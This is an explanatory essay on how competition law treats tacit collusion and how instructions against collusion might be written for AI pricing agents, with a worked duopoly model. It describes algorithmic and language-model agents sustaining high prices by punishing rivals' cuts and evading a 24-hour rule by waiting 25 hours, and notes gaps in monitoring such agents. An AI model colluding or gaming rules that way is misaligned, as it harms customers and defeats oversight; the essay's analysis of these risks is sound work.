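# Telling an AI pricing agent not to collude when the law forbids agreement, not high prices

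## What competition law forbids, and the prices it leaves alone

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids rival firms to agree on the prices they charge. It does not forbid high prices. In a market with few sellers, prices often stay high simply because each firm expects a price cut to start a price war, and courts in the United States and the European Union have long allowed such prices. Many firms now let programs set their prices, and researchers have begun to test language models in that job. A firm that wants its program to obey the law will want to tell it not to collude, but "collusion" can mean either an illegal agreement or lawful behaviour that looks just like one.

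Suppose two firms sell rival brands of the same product, and each unit costs them $1 to supply. If they really competed, both would charge about $1.47, but both charge $1.93. In one version, a sales manager at the first firm emails a counterpart at the second to propose $1.93, and the counterpart replies, "fine, from Monday". In the other, the firms never contact each other. The first firm raises its price and waits. The second firm's manager sees the new price on a public website, expects that undercutting it would only bring both firms' prices back down, and matches it.

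Customers pay the same price whether or not the managers email each other, but only the managers who emailed have broken the law, because they made an agreement. Without the emails, each firm decided independently, knowing only a published price. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by anticipating each other's behavior, without agreeing or communicating.

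### Agreement in American law

Section 1 of the U.S. Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between the states or with foreign countries. Violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Contract, combination and conspiracy each require an agreement between two or more independent actors, as the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains, so a firm that acts alone cannot violate Section 1 whatever it charges. Section 2 applies to single firms, but only those that monopolise or try to, and a firm that shares its market with three strong rivals seldom has the power to monopolise.

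American courts treat an agreement among competitors on price as illegal *per se*, so once a prosecutor or plaintiff has proved it, the firms cannot defend themselves by arguing that the price was reasonable or did no harm. The case therefore depends entirely on whether the firms agreed, and firms that agree on prices rarely sign anything. Courts examine other arrangements more closely. An exchange of market information among competitors, for instance, is usually not illegal per se, though Hovenkamp adds that it can support other evidence of price fixing.

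In *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a court may infer agreement from conduct. The president of the Crest, a new cinema in a shopping district about six miles from downtown Baltimore, had asked one film distributor after another for first-run films, and each refused for much the same reasons. The Court upheld a jury verdict for the distributors. It said the crucial question was whether the refusals stemmed "from independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". A jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but such behaviour does not conclusively prove one and is not itself an offence. The distributors could also explain their refusals without an agreement. They said the Crest could draw less than a tenth of a downtown cinema's audience, and that no downtown cinema would have consented to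 show the same film at the same time.

The word "tacit" is a trap here. A tacit *agreement*, such as a nod across a table, is still an agreement and still illegal. Tacit *collusion*, as economists and most judges now use the phrase, involves no agreement at all. The U.S. Supreme Court (1993) gave the second phrase its legal definition in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, a dispute between cigarette makers. Liggett, which sold cheap generic cigarettes, complained that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost to push it into raising its prices. The justices described tacit collusion as a process, "not in itself unlawful", by which firms in a concentrated market set a profit-maximising price because they recognise their shared interests and their dependence on each other's decisions. They also doubted that firms could manage it well. The signals are ambiguous and easy to misread, and "this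 anticompetitive minuet is most difficult to compose and to perform". (They did not rule tacit collusion out of the law altogether: it can be the injury at which some other prohibition aims, such as the rules on predatory pricing or on mergers.)

So a plaintiff who can show only that prices moved together will lose. *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct is as consistent with ordinary self-interested strategy as it is with conspiracy. The plaintiff also needs what lawyers call "plus factors", which are circumstances that make agreement a more likely explanation than separate decisions.

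A case about the price of text messages shows how hard it is to find good ones. Between 2005 and late 2008 the four big American carriers, AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, raised what they charged for a single message, in ten steps between them, from as little as 2 cents to 20. Customers sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court let the suit proceed on what looked like a strong set of plus factors:

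- the four firms had 90 per cent of the market;
- they allegedly swapped price information at meetings of their trade association;
- they raised prices while their costs were falling steeply;
- they had, the complaint said, all at once replaced a jumble of price structures with a uniform one and then put prices up by a third.

A little over four years later, after extensive document discovery, the same court threw the case out. Writing for the court in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, Richard Posner (2015) found that nearly all the evidence fitted tacit collusion as well as it fitted an express agreement. A small number of sellers makes a cartel easier to run, but it also makes it easier for firms to follow a price leader without one. When prices rise while costs fall, this shows that firms are not trying to take each other's customers, but each may have decided that separately.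 Some textbook signs of a cartel, such as market shares that never move or a burst of competition in everything except price, also fail to distinguish the two kinds of collusion, although their absence would be evidence against both.

The evidence that could have distinguished an agreement from independent pricing favored the carriers. They had not moved in step. For most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint, and AT&T waited months to see whether Sprint's increase would anger the public. It was suspicious that an AT&T executive had told the trade association's president that members about to do "something major" tended to give the group a heads-up, but long gaps separated the meetings from the price rises, and nobody could show what the members had told each other.

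The plaintiffs relied mostly on an email in which a T-Mobile employee called the latest price increase "colusive [sic]". Posner read it as a complaint about tacit collusion. The same employee had written earlier that the other carriers were raising prices "but that doesn't mean we have to follow", which suggests the employee didn't believe the firms had a deal. For anyone who writes instructions for pricing software, the most useful part of the opinion is probably its statement that a firm may lawfully raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise", provided it does not communicate with them about it. Some scholars, including Louis Kaplow of Harvard, think the law should condemn this too, but Posner answered that it does not and probably shouldn't.

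One American statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition", may go further. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that ban and has sued Amazon over an algorithm that allegedly raised prices where it predicted that other retailers would follow. Amazon argued that the ban, like the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. In September 2024 the district court disagreed and let the claim proceed, because the agency had alleged an anticompetitive purpose as well as tacit collusion. Donoho (2025), in *Ten Design Guidelines to Mitigate the Risk of AI Pricing Tool Noncompliance*, treats the case as a reason for designers to wait before they let an algorithm collude tacitly, and reports that the trial was then set for October 2026. The court did not decide whether Amazon's conduct was illegal, but its ruling means that tacit collusion is less clearly lawful under American law as a whole than under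 the Sherman Act.

### Concerted practices in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between "undertakings" (the EU's word for firms), decisions by their trade associations, and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Price fixing is the first example it lists. Because either object or effect is enough, an authority that proves an agreement's object is to fix prices need not also prove its effect on the market. In this respect the rule partly resembles the American per se rule. Article 101 allows an exemption for arrangements that improve production or distribution and pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, but a cartel that only fixes prices is very unlikely to qualify.

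The concerted practice is the looser category. The EU's top court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out its limits in *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), usually cited as *Wood Pulp II*. In 1984 the European Commission had found that forty wood pulp producers and three of their associations had coordinated prices, and it fined most of them. The producers announced their prices each quarter, at nearly the same time, in the same currency, and for years at the same level. The court defined a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of a concluded agreement but "knowingly substitutes for the risks of competition practical cooperation". Each firm must decide its market policy independently, but firms keep the right to "adapt themselves intelligently to the existing and anticipated conduct of their competitors".

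The case produced two holdings that still define the boundaries for pricing software. First, announcing a price to customers is not in itself an infringement, even when rivals can read the announcement, because the firm cannot be sure what the others will do. Second, parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is "the only plausible explanation" for it. Experts appointed by the CJEU found many other explanations. Pulp made up 50 to 75 per cent of the cost of paper, so paper makers had demanded early announcements. Buyers told each supplier what the others were asking, some producers bought pulp from one another, several shared agents, and an active trade press covered the market. News of a price could reach the whole industry within days or even hours. The experts thought the market's normal workings were a more plausible cause of uniform prices than concertation, and the Commission's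 case on parallel announcements failed.

European law is stricter about silence. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared online booking system called E-TURAS. Its administrator sent them a notice through the system's internal mail announcing a maximum discount of 3 per cent, and then, as Willkie's *The Court Rules on the Burden of Proof* (2016) recounts, changed the software to cap the discounts agencies could enter. The CJEU's 2016 judgment in *C 74/14*, known as *Eturas*, held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, even without evidence that they had talked to one another. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the matter to the authorities, or providing other evidence, such as a record of systematically granting discounts above the cap.

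Liability depended on whether an agency was aware of the notice. The law firm Steptoe put this limit in the title of its note on the case, *Cartel liability in the online space requires more than a sent e-mail*. But an agency that read the notice, said nothing and carried on could be liable, even though it had promised nothing to anyone. The judgment matters for shared pricing software, where a common supplier stands between competitors much as the administrator did. It also matters for any program that reads incoming messages on a firm's behalf, because someone will have to decide whether the firm was "aware" of what its program had read.

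*Antitrust Law and Coordination Through AI-Based Pricing Technologies* (Schmidt-Kessen and Huffman, 2024) concludes that tacit coordination, in which prices rise without any communication, falls outside the cartel prohibitions of both systems because each requires some evidence of a meeting of minds. That evidence has traditionally been a communication, the record of a meeting, or information passed through a third party.

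### How high prices hold without contact

The judges in these cases took it for granted that firms can keep prices up without talking. A small model shows how, with numbers. It is a market that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 to test pricing algorithms and that later experimenters have reused; Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, sets out the formulas. Two firms each pick a price, round after round. If firm 1 charges $p_1$ and firm 2 charges $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

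$$q_i = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units. Economists call this logit demand. It is easiest to think of 100 customers who each buy one unit or none. The 2 is the quality of the product. The lone 1 in the denominator is the outside option, buying nothing, whose value is set at 0 (and $e^0=1$). The 0.25 measures how different the two brands seem to customers: the smaller the number, the more of them switch over a small gap in price. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so a firm's profit is $(p_i-1)\,q_i$.

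The competitive price is the one at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single round, also called the Bertrand–Nash price. A firm that edges its price up earns more on each sale and loses some customers, and the two effects balance when

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the firm's share of the 100 customers. The solution is about 1.473. At that price each firm sells 47.1 units and earns 0.473 on each, a profit of 22.3. Note that the competitive price is well above cost, because the brands differ and each firm has customers who prefer it. A program that charges 47 per cent over cost in this market is not overcharging by the economist's yardstick.

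The monopoly price is the one that maximises the two firms' combined profit. Someone who owned both brands would lose sales only when customers stopped buying, not when they switched between brands. The condition therefore becomes $p = 1 + 0.25/(1-2s)$, which gives a price of about 1.925. At that price, each firm sells only 36.5 units but earns 33.7. About 21 of every 100 customers would have bought at the competitive price but buy nothing at the monopoly price.

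When both firms charge the monopoly price, each could earn more by undercutting the other. If its rival charges 1.925, a firm's most profitable price is about 1.662. At that price, the firm sells 62.2 units and earns 41.2, and the rival's profit drops to 20.1.

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own sales | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
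| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| One firm undercuts | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62.2 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

If the firms met only once, that would be the end of the high price. But they meet again. Suppose each firm charges 1.925 as long as the other does, and goes to the competitive price for ever once the other has cut. This is a reward-punishment strategy in its harshest form. A firm that undercuts gains 7.42 in the round when it cheats (41.17 less 33.75) and loses 11.46 in every round afterwards (33.75 less 22.29). Let $\delta$ be the weight it puts on next round's profit compared with this round's, so that $\delta=1$ means perfect patience. Keeping the price up pays if

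$$\frac{33.75}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 41.17 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 22.29,$$

which works out as

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{41.17-33.75}{41.17-22.29} = \frac{7.42}{18.88} \approx 0.39.$$

The threat is believable, too: once both firms are at the competitive price, neither can do better by leaving it alone.

A threshold of 0.39 is very low. A firm would have to value a dollar in the next round at less than 39 cents today before undercutting became profitable, and for a business that reprices weekly or daily the figure is close to a full dollar. Delay can make the high price harder to sustain. If the rival needs $k$ rounds to notice the cut and respond, the firm that undercuts earns the higher profit for all $k$ rounds, and the condition tightens to $\delta^k \ge 0.39$. With a weight of 0.9 per week, which is already impatient, the high price survives a lag of eight weeks but not nine. This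 explains the worry, which Schmidt-Kessen and Huffman report from the legal literature, that algorithms make collusion more stable simply because they detect and punish price cuts faster than people do.

The firms can also profit from colluding without charging the full monopoly price. At a price of 1.70, halfway between the two benchmarks, each earns 30.4, which gives it 71 per cent of the extra profit that the monopoly price would bring. The temptation to cheat is much smaller at that price, and a weight of about 0.17 is enough to sustain it.

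The arithmetic shows that 1.925 can last once both firms charge it, but not how they get there. The competitive price is just as stable, as are many prices in between, and the formulas don't determine which one the firms will reach. Firms that write to each other can settle on a price in a single email. Firms that don't must find it through moves and countermoves, the "minuet" that the Supreme Court thought so hard to dance. This is easier when sellers are few and similar, their products are alike, barriers to entry are high, and everyone can see prices. According to Schmidt-Kessen and Huffman, the prevailing opinion among scholars and enforcers has been that coordination among four or more firms is unlikely unless it is explicit. Posner, in a case involving four carriers, was less sure, and remarked that tacit collusion "appears to be common".

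### Measuring how high a price is

Experimenters need a way to compare prices across markets, and many use a collusion index. It places the average price $\bar{p}$ on a scale where the competitive price is 0 and the monopoly price is 1:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{p}-p^{N}}{p^{M}-p^{N}}$$

Here $p^N$ is the competitive price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. In the duopoly above, an average price of 1.70 gives $\Delta = (1.70-1.473)/(1.925-1.473)$, or about 0.50. The index is negative if the average price is below the competitive price and greater than 1 if it is above the monopoly price. Some researchers calculate the index from profits instead, which can give a quite different result. At the same price of 1.70, the profit-based index is 0.71.

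The name is unfortunate because the index measures only prices. The pair of managers who emailed each other and the pair who never did would both score 1. Calculating the index also requires both benchmarks. An experimenter can work these out because they wrote the demand formula, but in a real market someone has to estimate costs and demand, and the parties to a lawsuit will estimate them differently.

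### What a pricing agent is

A pricing agent is software that sets a firm's prices without a person approving each one. The simplest kind follows a fixed rule, such as matching the lowest competitor. The agents that matter most here run on a language model, a system like those behind ChatGPT and Claude that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. Language models aren't designed specifically for pricing, but a firm can use one as a pricing agent by giving it written instructions, called a prompt, and acting on the price it writes back.

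The agents that Garra tested, built to a design by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, are a reasonable example of AI pricing agents. In every round the model receives a new prompt that gives its goal of maximising the firm's long-run profit, the firm's unit cost and a price ceiling. The prompt also lists both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, but omits the demand formula. It ends with the "plans and insights" that the model wrote for itself in the previous round. The model reasons in writing, updates those notes and sets a price. It can communicate with the other firm only through its price.

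People say that such an agent "learns", which can mean three things. First, the agent reads the history in its prompt. If the last twenty price cuts each drew a price cut in return, the model can take that into account, but the model itself has not changed and would have no record of those cuts if the history were missing. Second, the agent keeps notes, so it does not start from scratch every round, and a conclusion such as "cuts start price wars" can outlast the rounds that led to it. Third, a developer can train the model on reward, adjusting its internal settings so that whatever brought in more profit becomes more likely. Older pricing algorithms of the type called Q-learning learn only from reward, and critics have long objected that they learn too slowly for real businesses to use. The agents in Garra's experiments did no such training. They had the history, their notes, and whatever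 the model had picked up about markets and price wars from its original training text.

Liability for algorithmic collusion, in Hovenkamp's view, depends on what the human participants agreed to do, and two firms that separately tell their agents to maximise profit have agreed to nothing. Donoho notes that legal scholars still dispute whether software could enter an agreement of its own accord. The agent's notes give investigators a written record of its reasoning. But a note that advises holding the price because the rival will probably hold too would, like the T-Mobile email, describe tacit collusion, which is lawful under the Sherman Act.

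## Why the law targets agreement, and the choice between rules and standards

American antitrust law punishes managers for emailing each other about prices, but not for silently matching them. American lawyers usually defend this distinction with an argument that Donald Turner, an antitrust scholar who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, made in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1962. As Panner recounts in *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep* (2018), Turner accepted that firms which keep prices up by watching one another might count as acting together under the wording of the Sherman Act, but he could think of nothing useful for a court to order them to do.

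A manager who knows that the shop opposite will match any price cut by Monday cannot ignore that when setting a price, so it would be futile for a judge to order firms to disregard how their rivals will react. If the judge instead ordered firms to charge a reasonable price, the judge would have to decide what that price was and revise it whenever costs or demand changed, which is the job of a public utility commission. The Capitol Forum's *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* similarly states that judges are badly placed to set prices and cannot forbid firms to react to each other.

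The difficulty is peculiar to markets with few sellers. An example from Farrell's *Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and Coordinated Effects* helps explain why. Suppose one of a hundred equal firms cuts its price and takes 10 sales from each of the other 99, or 990 in all. If each rival then does enough to win back 10 sales, it draws them from all the other firms, so the original price-cutter loses only about 10 of its 990 and can safely ignore the reactions. If there are only two firms, the rival can win its sales back only from the price-cutter, and the whole gain disappears.

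### Posner's reply and his retreat

Richard Posner, who decades later wrote the text-messaging opinion, was an associate professor at Stanford when he answered Turner in 1969. Some economists had assumed that a handful of rational sellers would arrive at the monopoly price more or less automatically. Posner pointed to newer work by the economist George Stigler, which showed that this does not necessarily happen. If firms must act deliberately to keep prices high, they can also choose not to. Posner wrote in a 2001 book that "Tacit collusion is not an unconscious state", a passage Kaplow quotes in *Direct Versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing* (2011). Turner had pictured an injunction, which is an order about future conduct. Posner preferred damages and fines for past conduct, which leave each firm to work out how to avoid them.

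The usual prescription for the size of a fine, which Kaplow adopts, is the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the two-firm market where the competitive price is $1.47, moving to the monopoly price of $1.93 raises the firms' combined profit by about $22.90 a round. It costs their customers about $38.80, including what people lose when they stop buying. (With logit demand, customers' gain from the market is $100\times 0.25\times\ln\left(1+\sum_i e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}\right)$, and the loss is the difference between its values at the two prices.) If the authorities catch one such scheme in four, the fine should be four times $38.80, or about $155 for each round of high prices. If the firms split the fine equally, each has a one-in-four chance of paying half, for an expected fine of about $19.40 a round. Since each firm gains only about $11.50 a round from the higher price, it would do better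 to compete.

Posner held this view for decades and then gave it up. In 2013 Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow published *Competition Policy and Price Fixing*, which argued for treating tacit collusion as price fixing and credited Posner's 1969 article with some of the key insights. In Harvard Law School's *Fixing Price Fixing*, Posner said the book was likely to become the definitive work on its subject, but he rejected its main recommendation. By Panner's account, he decided that Turner had been right about the remedy.

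Posner gave his reasons in the text-messaging opinion, mostly as questions. He asked what price a seller should charge if the most profitable price is illegal because rivals charge it too. Requiring cost plus a reasonable return would bring back utility regulation. He also asked about a newcomer who enters a market with few sellers and charges the going price, or slightly less. That newcomer would be a tacit colluder, and punishing it would discourage entry that might bring prices down. He also considered "sleepers", customers who stay with one seller out of habit. Firms may leave each other's sleepers alone for fear of retaliation, and he doubted that a court could say how hard they must try to win them.

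These questions are harder to answer than Turner's. A heavy fine gives a firm a reason to avoid the forbidden price, but doesn't help it work out which price that is.

### Kaplow's case against the agreement requirement

Kaplow (2015), in *Competition Agencies and Price Fixing*, thinks the agreement requirement is inconsistent. He uses the example of two petrol stations on opposite corners. One raises the price on its sign, the other follows, and both prices stay up. Almost nobody calls this an agreement, although the owners have communicated very precisely through their signs. If they met in a bar and said the same things aloud, everybody would call it an agreement. So the law condemns some communications and permits others with the same content and the same effect on drivers. In Kaplow's view, this distinction depends on the form of the communication rather than the harm it causes.

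Kaplow argues that the agreement requirement does the most harm when a court has good evidence that firms coordinated but no record of a meeting, so it must infer from the circumstances whether they talked. With thirty sellers of very different products, coordination is implausible, and the defendants should win. With eight similar sellers, coordination is possible but would probably take some talking, so the court may infer that they talked. With two sellers of an identical product, coordination is easiest and the likely harm is greatest, but the defendants can say they had no need to talk, and they win. Kaplow calls this the paradox of proof. The four American phone carriers benefited from something close to it.

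His alternative, which he calls the direct approach, would hold firms liable when there is strong enough evidence that they coordinated to raise prices, by whatever means. Today, a memo in which a manager "knows" that a rival will match a price increase proves too little, because it shows that the firms had an understanding but not how they reached it. Under the direct approach, the memo would be strong evidence. A language-model pricing agent writes this kind of note to itself.

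The direct approach does not ban high prices in themselves. Kaplow accepts that firms which cannot coordinate at all may still charge more than cost, as both firms do at $1.47, and he leaves such prices alone. Some object that a lone monopolist may lawfully charge what three coordinating firms may not. Kaplow replies that competition law deliberately treats groups more strictly, and that the objection would also legalise ordinary cartels. Others object that he wants judges to regulate prices, and he replies that penalties deter without anyone ordering a particular price. This reply answers Turner's argument better than it answers Posner's later one, because a firm still has to know where coordination begins. Kaplow concedes that detection is difficult, that mistaken findings would frighten firms away from legitimate conduct, and that nobody knows enough about how firms coordinate to be confident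 which regime is best.

Panner, who represented Verizon in the text-messaging case, suggests a way to reduce the mistakes, which is to distinguish price increases that are profitable only if rivals follow from those that are profitable regardless. An airline that introduces a fee for checked bags may profit even if no other airline copies it, so airlines that do copy it are imitating a good idea. Panner thinks the carriers' increases were of this sort and did not amount even to tacit collusion. In the two-firm market, by contrast, a firm that went from $1.47 to $1.93 on its own would see its profit fall from 22.3 to 11.8, so it would raise its price that way only if it expected its rival to follow.

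### Giving the order to a program

All three scholars had human managers in mind. The economist Harrington (2018) observed that existing doctrine rests on the difficulty of knowing a person's strategy, whereas a program's strategy is in its code, which an investigator can, in principle, read. He therefore proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, applies the point to Turner's problem, arguing that a court can tell firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without controlling prices or suppressing public price information. He concludes that tacit collusion by algorithm should be classed with tacit agreement, which the Sherman Act already covers. The Capitol Forum makes the narrower claim that courts can enjoin firms from using *shared* algorithms that support high prices.

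The order that Turner thought impossible is easy to write for a program. Given its rival's current price, the program must choose the price that earns the most in this round, without forecasting what the rival will do next. A manager could hardly avoid making that forecast, but a program can be written without one. If both firms start at $1.93 and take turns following the order, the first cuts to $1.66, the second to $1.55, and the next three moves are to $1.51, $1.49 and $1.48. Those five moves bring the price within a cent of the competitive level without a judge having to set it.

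So Turner was wrong, at least about software, that a court could not coherently order a seller to disregard its rivals' reactions. But the order would also stop a firm from offering a low introductory price to win repeat customers, or from holding back stock for December, because both mean giving up profit now for profit later. This leaves a milder version of Posner's worry, that the court can say what the program must do but may forbid much ordinary business in the process.

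Hiding rivals' prices from the agent achieves less than one might expect, though it seems like a milder order, because the agent can still detect a rival's price cut from its own sales. An agent that charges $1.93 sells 36.5 units when its rival charges the same, but only 21.7 if the rival cuts its price to $1.66.

Language models also weaken Harrington's premise. An investigator can read the prompt, but the strategy comes from both the prompt and billions of numerical settings inside the model, which nobody can read as a programmer reads code. A firm can rewrite the prompt in a minute and still not know what strategy will result. Beneke was less worried about the opacity of neural networks in pricing software, because customers had already pushed the software's makers toward more transparent algorithms. That may hold for a specialised product, but it is less reassuring about a general-purpose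 model that a firm rents from someone else. The practical course with such a model is to test what the agent does.

### What rules and standards cost

A court or firm that gives an agent orders must decide how precise to make them. "Never contact a competitor" is a rule, because its author fixes the content beforehand. "Compete independently" is a standard, because whoever judges the agent later must work out what it required. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice as an economic problem. A rule costs more to write, because its author must investigate and settle cases in advance, while a standard costs more to apply, because everyone who wants to comply must predict its content, often with a lawyer's help, and a court must then work it out again. The author of a rule does this work once for everybody, which is worthwhile when the conduct is frequent and similar from case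 to case, but may cost more than it saves when the conduct is rare or varied.

Let $F_R$ and $F_S$ be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and $c_R$ and $c_S$ the costs of applying each to one decision. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of decisions passes

$$n^* = \frac{F_R-F_S}{c_S-c_R}.$$

Suppose a shop's agent sets 5,000 prices a day. The figures in this example are invented, but the proportions are plausible. A good rule costs $200,000 to write, which pays for lawyers, economists and engineers, and then almost nothing to apply. A standard costs $5,000 to write. The rule therefore has to save $195,000 to break even, and how soon it does depends on who applies the standard.

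| Who applies the standard | Cost per price | Cost per day | Rule is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer | $50 | $250,000 | Less than a day |
| A language model | $0.01 | $50 | 3,900 days |
| The same model, if it misjudges 1 price in 100 and each mistake costs $20 | $0.21 | $1,050 | 186 days |

If a lawyer applies the standard, the textbook conclusion holds, and a firm that sets thousands of prices a day needs a rule. If a machine applies it cheaply, that conclusion nearly reverses, because the rule would take more than ten years to pay for itself. But even a low error rate cuts that time to about six months, so the cost of applying the standard matters much less than the cost of getting it wrong.

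Rules go wrong too. The rule "Do not raise a price within 24 hours of a competitor's increase" is over-inclusive, meaning that it forbids harmless conduct. If a supplier raises the wholesale price for everyone on Monday morning, competitive sellers will all want to raise their prices that afternoon. The rule is also under-inclusive, because it permits an agent to follow every increase 25 hours later.

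An agent can evade the rule without intending to. If the rule blocks the first 24 hours, a search for profitable prices will lead the agent to the twenty-fifth. The delay also does little to protect customers. In the two-firm market with one round a day, the firm that raises its price first loses about 10.5 in profit while it waits for the other to follow. Once the other does, the first firm earns about 11.5 more per day than at the competitive price, so it recovers the loss in one day.

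A more detailed rule could make an exception for sellers whose own costs have risen. Kaplow separated the question of how detailed a law is from the question of when its content is decided. Either a rule or a standard can be simple or complex, so it is misleading to compare a simple rule with a subtle standard and blame the difference on rules as such. Software can apply a hundred exceptions as easily as one, but somebody still has to think of them, and each exception creates another boundary for the agent to find. A judge applying a standard can look past the 25-hour delay to its purpose, but the firm will not know what the judge will decide when it sets the price.

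### Letting the machine interpret the standard

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a general goal, and machines would predict how it applied to every situation and send each person a specific command, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. For example, a rule limits drivers to 60 miles an hour, and a standard requires them to drive reasonably. A micro-directive would tell a particular driver on a wet evening to stay below 43. This would give drivers the certainty of a rule while keeping the law as flexible as a standard.

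The obvious micro-directive for pricing is a maximum price, such as $1.52 for this shampoo until noon. That is price regulation, the remedy that Turner and the later Posner most wanted to avoid, and automation doesn't remove their objections to it. The system issuing the directives would need data on the firm's costs, which the firm knows best and has reason to exaggerate. It would also need a goal precise enough to optimise, but Kaplow and Posner disagreed about whether tacit collusion should be illegal at all. It could be trained on past judgments instead, but very few of them concern pricing agents. A further danger, specific to this field, is that competitors who all receive their maximum price from the same source could converge on it.

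More modestly, a firm could give the standard to the agent itself. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about competition law, and it can interpret an instruction such as "price independently of your competitors" in circumstances that no rule-writer foresaw. But its judgement is a prediction of how a court would judge the price, and it comes from the same system that the firm has told to maximise profit, so someone else ought to check it.

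A person can check only a sample of the agent's prices. If a lawyer reviews five of the 5,000 prices set each day and one in a hundred violates the standard, the lawyer will find a violation about once every 20 days, and in that time the agent will have set about 1,000 bad prices. A second language model could review them all, but it may miss the same violations as the first, especially if both come from the same developer. A more basic problem is that a reviewer can rarely judge an agent from a single price. An agent that punishes price cuts and one that doesn't may both charge $1.93 for months and differ only when a rival cuts its price. The reviewer needs the price history and, ideally, a chance to see how the agent responds to a cut.

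In *Concertation and Automation*, a thesis on EU law, Gannon (2022) argues that competition law, which developed around human decision-makers, now has to give firms standards for how they design, introduce and monitor artificial ones. On that view, the people who built and supervised the agent are responsible for their choices, and nobody has to assess whether the agent used good judgement in setting each of its 5,000 prices.

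### Four places to attach a specification

An instruction not to collude, whether a rule or a standard, must refer to something the agent does or brings about. There are four main candidates.

| What the specification covers | Example | Type of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | "Send nothing to a competitor." | Process |
| Data used | "Do not use competitors' unpublished prices." | Process |
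| Strategy followed | "Do not punish a rival for cutting its price." | Process |
| Prices reached | "Stay within 5 per cent of the competitive price." | Outcome |

A process definition identifies collusion by how prices came about, and an outcome definition by the resulting prices or profits. Existing law is mainly about process, and its focus on messages is especially clear in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act*, which defines a tacit agreement as interdependent conduct coordinated by earlier conversations. Limits on messages and data work well as rules because an outsider can check the agent's logs against the instruction without deciding whether any price was too high.

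Restrictions on strategy are also process definitions, but they usually depend partly on outcomes. Harrington would prohibit algorithms that support supracompetitive prices, so someone has to determine which ones do. Kaplow's direct approach also combines process and outcomes, but it begins with the harm from high prices and still requires evidence that the firms coordinated.

Any definition that depends on collusion will miss some harm. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets without collusion, and that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start the process. A limit on prices could catch this. Although such a limit has the form of a rule, somebody must estimate the competitive price before applying it, and a small error is enough to condemn an innocent firm. An auditor who believes that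 a unit costs $1.00 to supply will put the competitive price in the two-firm market at $1.47, and a 5 per cent margin will allow prices up to $1.55. If the true cost is $1.10, the competitive price is $1.56, and two firms that compete as hard as the model allows will both exceed the limit.

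## Pricing agents that reach high prices without exchanging a message

An agent can obey a ban on contacting competitors and still charge far more than the competitive price. Economists have shown this in simulated markets where the agents could affect each other only through prices, first with simple learning programs and later with language models. Researchers mostly agree that prices rise in these markets but disagree about why. The reason matters to anyone writing an instruction to prevent high prices.

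### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in charge of the two firms in the market where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price it could charge, given what both firms charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round the program corrects one of them:

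$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \delta V)$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just earned, $V$ is the highest entry for the situation it now faces, $\delta$ is the weight on future profits (0.95 in the main experiment), and $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to the prices with the highest entries.

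Once the programs' behaviour settled, they earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that the monopoly price would bring. If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. Markets with three or four firms also kept much of the extra profit. When Calvano and colleagues lowered $\delta$ to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly counted, the share of extra profit fell to 16 per cent, as expected if the threat of punishment had been holding prices up.

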